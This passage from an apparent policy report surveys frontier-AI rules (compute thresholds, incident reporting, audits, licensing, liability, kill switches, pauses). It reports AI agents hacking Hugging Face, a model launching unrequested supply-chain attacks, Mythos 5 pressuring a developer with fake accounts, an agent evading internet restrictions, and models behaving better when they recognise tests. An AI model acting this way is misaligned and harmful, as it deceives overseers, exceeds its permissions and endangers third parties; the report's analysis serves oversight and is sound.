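where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

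Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26, which Biden's order introduced and the states kept. The model is therefore subject to the EU's strictest duties but not to SB 53. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

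California and New York also reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and around 15 between the two compute thresholds, and concludes that the American laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That count of developers is almost certainly too low. Developers seldom publish parameter counts or training data sizes any more, so Epoch has to estimate training compute from outside, whereas the laws depend on the compute a developer actually used. Anthropic, which is missing from CSIS's count, published a compliance framework for California's SB 53 before the law took effect.

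Regulators like compute because a developer can calculate it from its plans before the model exists, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. But compute is becoming a steadily worse guide to those abilities. If training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, as Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors estimated, abilities that take 10^26 FLOP today will take 4 × 10^25 next year and 6.4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the European threshold.

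This has already happened to some extent. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts the training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. With comparatively little further training, DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on several reasoning tests in January 2025.

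Compute used after the main training run is the other problem. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but no threshold counts the compute a model uses when it answers people's questions, and models often give better answers if they can reason for longer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If Llama 3.1 405B wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning on each of a billion questions, it would use about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, twice its training compute, and its legal status wouldn't change. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, a weaker model.

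Newsom had raised this weakness when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law about the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The EU addresses it by letting the AI Office designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. California legislators considered and dropped a slower version, in which the attorney general would have asked the legislature to extend the law. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible measure, though it can't be applied before a model is released.

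A crude threshold is tolerable for a reporting duty, because if a harmless model crosses it, the developer only has some extra paperwork. A threshold that decided which models a developer may build would have to be much more accurate.

### Registration and regular reports

Registration lets a government know who is building frontier models. Biden's executive order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above a compute threshold, who held the finished models, how those models were protected, and how they performed in safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting this information every quarter, but it never finalized the rule. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to register.

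Governments learn more from the regular reports than from the names, most of which any journalist could list. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model before they release it. Normally every three months, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries cover unreleased models like the ones behind METR's findings at Anthropic.

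Officials' powers to act on the reports vary a lot. The European Commission can demand more documents, test a model itself and impose fines. In California, the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the rules, but the emergency office mostly collects reports and publishes an anonymised summary once a year.

All of this depends on the developer's own account. METR could tell that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration only because it had also read the private version. An office without technical staff would have trouble telling a thorough summary from a thin one.

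### When something goes wrong

Incident reports are meant to cover what the regular reports miss. California and Illinois give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice, which spells out the Act's duties for companies that choose to sign it, allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, property, rights or the environment. California also takes reports from the public, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.

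The definitions probably matter more than the deadlines, which get most of the attention. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the attack caused no death, injury or actual catastrophe, which rules out three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, so lawyers could argue either way. The European category for cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, though it is less clear whether it would cover an unreleased research model.

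Two congressmen repeated the mistake in the AI Kill Switch Act, which they introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require reports of incidents within 15 days. But it leaves out incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), even though the attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

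Rules also need to specify when a reporting deadline starts, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took a week to connect the attack to its own agents. Short deadlines may even discourage companies from looking closely for incidents. Aviation addresses this by rewarding candour. American pilots can report their near misses confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator then usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. AI has had many more near misses than disasters so far, so a system that required reports only after deaths would collect very little information.

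### Protecting the people who know

Employees often know about problems before their company reports them, if it ever does. Whistleblower laws forbid companies from punishing employees who tell the government about them. California, Illinois and the EU have such protection for staff of AI developers. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for internal warnings. An early version of New York's RAISE Act included whistleblower protection, but legislators removed it, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

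Whistleblowers give officials a reason to investigate and an idea of where to look. In 2021 Frances Haugen left Facebook with thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, who could then ask for specific documents instead of general assurances.

CSIS describes the protections as cheap and highly effective. They are clearly cheap, but their effectiveness depends on who is covered. SB 53 chiefly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across a strange message board might have to rely on more general employment law. A whistleblower who keeps her job may still worry about finding another, because few companies do this work. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it, with their vested shares at stake. It stopped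 after the press found out.

### Testing before release

A government learns from reports and whistleblowers what people inside the company believe about a model. In a pre-deployment evaluation, the developer gives outsiders access to the model before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, so they can test for themselves whether it can break into computers, help with a dangerous pathogen or escape its test environment.

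Such testing is voluntary in both Britain and the United States. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, before Trump's June order. The order makes the arrangement more formal and concentrates on finding software flaws before attackers do. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

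Accounts differ on how much time the order gives the government. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) reads it as giving officials up to 30 days before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. (A draft in May had said 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.) Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) instead describes 30 days before broader release. On BGR's reading, the public might get the model later still.

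Voluntary testing produces useful findings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with its cyber safeguards off. In 29.2% of runs of a full simulation, the model completed a *supply-chain attack* (hiding malicious code in software that other people install) against targets outside its task, though nobody had asked it to. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs. AISI published the results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so outsiders could not use them to object beforehand.

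It also works only while the developer is willing. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company declined to give AISI the model beforehand, although it gave access to similar American organisations. AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had not explained the decision when IT Pro published, and British officials reportedly saw signs of a wider protectionist shift. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get new models from either company.

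Mythos 5.1 was tested, so Anthropic did not avoid all scrutiny. But the British government had no right to access the model, and could say only that it still worked closely with the company. Voluntary access is a weak basis for policy, particularly when the developer is based in another country.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework with a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release and found that it might not bind anyone, because CAISI could not block a model and a developer could release it anyway if the evaluators missed a deadline. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and an evaluation keeps one team busy for six weeks. One team could finish eight of the 20 models, and the other 12 would be released without a completed evaluation. Three teams could evaluate all 20. The rule's effect would therefore depend almost entirely on the agency's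 budget.

### When a model recognises the test

More staff won't help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, a the rate at which it misbehaves when it recognises one, and b the rate at which it misbehaves otherwise. Testers observe

r × a + (1 − r) × b

A model might misbehave in 10% of the situations it treats as real and 1% of those it identifies as tests. If it identifies half of the tests, testers see misbehaviour in 5.5% of them. If its successor has the same two rates but identifies 90% of the tests, testers see misbehaviour in 1.9% of them, so the successor looks much safer even though it is just as dangerous.

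AISI and Anthropic have a real dispute of this kind. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. The observed rate of bad behaviour can't settle the dispute, because it would fall either way, through a lower b if training improved or a higher r if the models recognised the test more often.

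A developer could also wrongly dismiss a test result as play-acting, because a model might do something terrible in a test when it thinks no real person will suffer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this excuse by replaying the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

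That seems a good rule for bad results, but there is no equally good rule for clean ones. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, as researchers did when they hid hiring tests among ordinary applications, or check the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. They can also compare test results with records of real use, though usually only the developer has those records.

### Who audits, and who pays

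While an evaluation examines a model, an audit checks whether the company runs the tests it says it runs, guards its models as promised and reports what it must. Among the enacted American laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require them only to disclose whether they used one, because legislators in both states tried to mandate audits but dropped the requirement. The EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to one already considered safe and for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator.

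California is now trying to create the auditors first. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish, by January 2028, criteria for designating *independent verification organisations* with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405, which Newsom signed with it, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. But under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. A company's main incentive, a modest one, is that a court hearing a claim for harm may take an audit into account.

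Auditors' independence is a good reason for worry. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR took no fee for its conclusions and published plenty that embarrassed OpenAI, but it is awkward for an auditor to need its client's help to afford the work.

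SB 813 lets a developer pay its own verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Experience in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this isn't enough. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is easier than judging a safety framework, so an AI auditor would have more room to favour a client. A state could copy the random assignment and the central fund quite cheaply, but SB 813 includes neither.

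Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the government must do these checks itself at first, because no private market for them exists yet, and hand them over gradually. This is feasible with only about five frontier developers to cover, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks it could also be faster and more independent. Anthropic prefers outside evaluators. Under its draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), they would register with the Commerce Department and have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November Amodei also proposed evaluators who work inside the company with "employee-like access". They would see much more than visiting evaluators do, but would need safeguards to keep them independent of the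 company's staff.

Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September. It also includes an external auditor, but nobody can sue a company that ignores the accord.

Even an honest audit can only check a company against a standard. A company audited against its own framework can pass easily if the framework is vague. California's government recommended on 18 November that the state set baseline standards, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, but the legislature has not acted on the recommendation.

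### Cost, overlapping laws and reports that nobody acts on

Critics of these rules come from two directions. Some think they ask too much of companies and others think they achieve too little.

R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53's published reports could expose trade secrets or security flaws and impose heavy compliance costs. The cost is easy to exaggerate for large developers. If compliance took 20 people at $400,000 each, it would cost $8 million a year, or 1.6% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.04% for one that earns $20 billion. The same cost would seriously burden a start-up, which is a reason to keep the threshold. The risk of exposing secrets is a stronger objection. The laws let developers black out sensitive parts, but at Anthropic those parts included most of METR's best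 evidence. Confidential reports to a regulator, like SB 53's summaries on internal models, avoid much of this conflict between disclosure and secrecy, provided the regulator can understand the reports and keep them confidential.

The complaint about overlapping state laws has more political force. Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country and that a costly patchwork of laws would hurt America in its race with China. But few of those bills concern frontier models, and the frontier laws already enacted are similar. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in danger, meets all three states' deadlines. The differences are more irritating than crippling, and one federal law could remove them.

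Congress is arguing over what such a law would do to stronger state rules. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Bullock (2026, *Congress Should Do Something*) called the sponsors' earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but still thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. As of 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill to displace only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

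The SAFE AI Act takes the same position. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A floor leaves companies with some duplication. But Illinois could require audits only because no federal ceiling stopped it, and a ceiling now would keep states from trying different designs before anyone knows which is best. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which makes a floor more likely, though Trump can veto it.

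Another objection is that disclosure changes nothing. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Disclosure alone has sometimes worked. In 1986 Congress made American factories publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they released, without limiting the amounts. Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, though some of the fall may reflect changes in how factories measured. But neighbours and investors could compare factories by the pounds they released, and safety frameworks provide no such figure for comparing developers. SB 53 also lets a developer loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

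The replies to this charge are therefore only partly convincing. Published reports give courts, insurers and customers information they can act on, and they give legislators evidence for stronger rules later, but none of this happens quickly. California can penalise a developer that lies about a dangerous model, but SB 53 gives the state no power to delay the release if the developer honestly reports the danger a week beforehand.

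## Rules that can stop, slow or penalise development

To keep an AI system off the market when its dangers have been openly reported, a government needs power over its release or over the developer's money, computers or staff. Licences, liability, shutdown orders and pauses each provide some of that power. If the danger turns out to be small, they will have imposed a far greater burden than a reporting duty would have. Most of them also depend on technical judgments that nobody can yet make reliably.

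### Licences

Under a licensing law, a developer may not release a model until officials approve it. A vague safety report therefore delays the release, whereas under a reporting law it has almost no consequences for the developer. The developer also has to show that the model is safe, rather than the government having to show that it is dangerous. Drug companies and aircraft makers already work under such rules.

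The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and approval for each release, and would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) summarises the SAFE AI Act, under which testers assigned by the government would check models before release or broad internal use. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

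Senate negotiators discussed a weaker power in September. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Under this system, models would reach the public unless officials acted in time. An understaffed agency would therefore let dangerous models through, rather than delay safe ones as it would under a licensing law.

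Rules that can stop, slow or penalise AI development need a test with a pass mark. Before regulators certify an airliner, the manufacturer has to show that a catastrophic failure is likely no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate that rate from the failure rates of parts, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for an AI model.

If dangerous models are rare, most of the models stopped by even a fairly good test would be safe. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and one is dangerous. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones would stop, on average, 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about 70% of its refusals would be mistakes. The test could still be worthwhile if the dangerous model might kill thousands of people. But the agency would spend much of its time defending refusals that later looked foolish,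 and politicians would be tempted to make the agency more lenient.

### The limit of damages

Liability leaves developers free to release a model and makes them pay for the harm afterwards. It has the advantage of using what developers know, since they can usually judge better than an official which precautions are worthwhile. If a precaution reduces the probability of a harm H by d, a company that has to pay for all of the harm will spend up to d × H on the precaution, which is also what it is worth to society. But a company with assets A can't pay more than A, so it will spend only up to

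d × min(H, A)

A company with $10 billion in assets can pay for at most 1% of a $1 trillion harm. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of that harm from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth $1 billion a year to society but only $10 million a year to the company. If the company cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $11 million a year on the precaution.

A company's market value overstates how much it could pay after causing a disaster. Kornbluh reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which on paper would cover the whole loss. But most of that value comes from profits that investors expect in future, which would largely disappear after such a disaster.

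Governments can require insurance, as they do for nuclear power. Each American reactor operator must carry about $500 million of cover, and after a larger accident all the operators contribute to a pool worth roughly $16 billion. A pool of that size would cover 1.6% of a trillion-dollar harm. Insurers would also struggle to set a price because they have no record of AI catastrophes.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for small accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose that for every 1,000 accidents of a certain kind, each doing $100 million of damage, there is one catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A company that could pay only $10 billion would leave $990 billion of that catastrophe unpaid, or $990 million for each small accident. If courts added this to the ordinary damages, the company would pay $1.09 billion per accident, which it could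 afford. It would then have a reason to prevent the whole class of accidents. The method fails if the catastrophe comes first. Courts would also have to estimate the ratio of small accidents to catastrophes, on which experts disagree enormously.

Victims also have to prove their case, and someone whose bank account was emptied by a hacker may be unable to show that the hacker used a particular model or that its developer was careless. Kornbluh describes two current proposals. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for injuries they could reasonably foresee, with steeper penalties for wilful violations. Senator Mark Kelly would hold companies liable if they knowingly hide serious risks. Kelly's rule would burden honest developers less, but it would need to be combined with compulsory testing, because otherwise companies could avoid liability by not looking for risks.

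The Senate negotiators considered a *duty of care* that officials could enforce before anyone was hurt. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, combined duties before release with penalties afterwards. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to

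- write and follow a safety plan,
- protect the model from theft,
- hire an outside auditor every year,
- keep the ability to shut down every copy under their control, and
- hold a model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of *critical harm*, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, on top of any damages. Financial losses had to reach $500 million to count as a critical harm, and a $10 million penalty is only 2% of that, so the duty to hold back a dangerous model mattered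 more than the fine.

Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported California's SB 1047. After amendments softened the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Many developers of open-weight models feared being held responsible for what others did with their models, although the final text made anyone who spent over $10 million modifying a model responsible for the modified version. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it lacked supporting evidence and singled out large models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the requirement to publish safety plans, dropped the duty to withhold dangerous models, and capped fines at $1 million per violation.

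### Anthropic's promise to pause

If-then commitments were supposed to protect the public until governments wrote rules. Anthropic published the first prominent one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, an idea taken from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes that pledge and similar ones from OpenAI and Meta, which promised in 2025 to halt development of models they could not make safe.

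Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, it decided that security at its third safety level need not stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Shortly afterwards it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies mainly on regular risk reports and published safety goals.

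The new condition is understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose the market to a less careful one. But the promise now applies only when Anthropic is well ahead and would lose least by pausing, not in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

A company has a financial reason to keep a voluntary promise as long as

R > D

where R is what it would lose in reputation by breaking the promise and D is what it would lose by keeping it. If a pause means three months without new sales, D is about $50 million for a company that earns $200 million a year and $10 billion for one that earns $40 billion. R would have to grow 200-fold to keep up. A promise that a small company makes sincerely can therefore become too expensive for the same company a few years later, without anyone having lied.

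Anthropic's policy still did some good. The company applied its stricter safeguards to Opus 4 in 2025 before it was sure that the model needed them, though no law required it to. Because the policy was public, outsiders could see each time the company weakened it, but they could only complain. Kornbluh reports that by the time Anthropic sold shares to the public, it was warning investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

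Kelly's safety framework would turn this kind of commitment into law, so a developer could not lower the standard when a rival caught up. *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Kelly announced new AI legislation on 22 September and presented it as a benefit to American workers. Kornbluh writes that the framework would give technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to grade the dangers of AI models, from cyberattacks to loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The agencies would also have to decide, within the same six months, which safeguards developers must have at each level of danger.

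Six months is very little time, since the safety levels for germs draw on decades of laboratory infections. Kornbluh wants default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it threatened to ban the dumping of untreated waste on land unless regulators wrote treatment standards. Regulators finished the last of the standards as the deadline arrived in 1990.

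### Shutdown orders

Officials also need a way to act when a model proves dangerous after release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to cut off users, stop a model from running, or shut it down entirely. It covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to develop at cloud-computing prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

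Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than the government, would carry out an order from the Secretary of Homeland Security, and officials would check compliance by audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also take the matter to a federal appeals court.

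The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary may issue an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". A finding before release that a model could build a weapon would not trigger the power. But the definition of an incident is very broad. Besides at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage, it includes any case outside structured testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A coding assistant that secretly deletes a failing test to finish its task would arguably qualify. The order has to be proportionate, which gives companies some protection, but the secretary would have a lot of discretion.

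The bill would fine violators up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. A company that made $20 billion a year from one system would take in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not make it obey. The bill would also let the secretary refer a case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene.

In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. The first objection is strong, since OpenAI itself took a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its agents, and the bill would not have covered that attack anyway. The second objection applies to almost any safety standard, and it supports setting a demanding standard more than it supports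 having none.

The greater difficulty is that shutting down a widely used model also does harm. Hospitals and banks that relied on it would need a replacement. The federal bill lets regulators require a switch to a backup or an earlier version, but officials would still hesitate more to order a shutdown as dependence on the model grew. Nobody can shut down an open-weight model once strangers have copied it. According to Kornbluh, an expert report that Newsom commissioned addresses one weakness in the federal bill by recommending that developers prove their shutdown mechanism works.

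### Pauses that happened and pauses that did not

The people who want to stop development itself disagree about what should stop, and for how long.

| Proposal or action | What stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of AI that outperforms people at nearly everything | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
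| OpenAI, August and September 2026 | Some training runs, later training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | When OpenAI is confident in its new safeguards |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Hacking tests by outsiders and riskier kinds of training | After several weeks |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Advanced AI development, and superintelligence permanently | The pause ends when a new department has staff and safety rules |

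No leading developer stopped training in response to the 2023 letter, and Musk, who had signed it, launched his own AI company that July. The Future of Life Institute had cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety rules. But most of those biologists worked at universities and had no investors waiting for the results.

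OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks and stay in business. However, they followed accidents, and each company chose what to stop and when to resume. Anthropic also kept developing new models, and three of those that METR later examined finished training between July and October.

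In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed slowing progress rather than halting it, with outside evaluators in each company, coordination among developers, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Other leaders had attached similar conditions. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Hassabis saying in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too.

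A temporary pause on large training runs may also delay AI less than it seems. If chips and training algorithms kept improving at the yearly rates that Bengio and colleagues estimated, the same money would buy 1.9 times as much effective training after a six-month pause (the square root of 1.4 × 2.5). Developers could then make up much of the lost progress in one jump, which might be harder to oversee than a series of small steps. The figure is probably too high, because researchers need large runs to learn which algorithms work.

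A ban has to define what it forbids. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published at the start of September, defined superintelligence to include any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks. Some existing models arguably do that. The version of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. This definition is better, but a developer might not find out that a model meets it until after training.

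The bill would also forbid recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as AI building more advanced versions of itself without human input. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision, so an inspector would have to decide how much supervision counts as human input.

Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction. Prison solves part of the problem with damages, because an executive can't insure against a sentence or leave it to a bankrupt company. In March, Sanders had also introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. Inspectors can find a building site much more easily than a forbidden line of research. But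 such a moratorium would also hold back harmless uses of AI, and developers could keep using the data centres they have.

### Support from employees and the public

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement supporting the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. The 2025 superintelligence statement had a much wider range of signatories. Hinton, who had refused to sign the 2023 letter, signed it, along with former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 100,000 others.

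An AP-NORC poll in September 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to an AP story on WPXI. This is a weak guide to policy, because people who think AI is moving too fast can still disagree about a six-month pause, licensing or a permanent ban. The result also doesn't show what they would give up for slower progress.

In December, a new group called Irreplaceable started a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement won ballot measures in eight states in 1982. The superpowers never froze their arsenals, though in 1987 they agreed to scrap a class of missiles. Lieu, now one of the Democratic leaders in the House, wants his bill passed before January, Broadband Breakfast reports. Trump has suggested he would not sign new AI rules because he thinks existing powers are enough, and Congress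 would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

### Protecting the companies already in front

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objects that strict rules would help the biggest companies. In September, Amodei asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that rivals could discuss safety and a slower pace. Ferguson replied that companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint.

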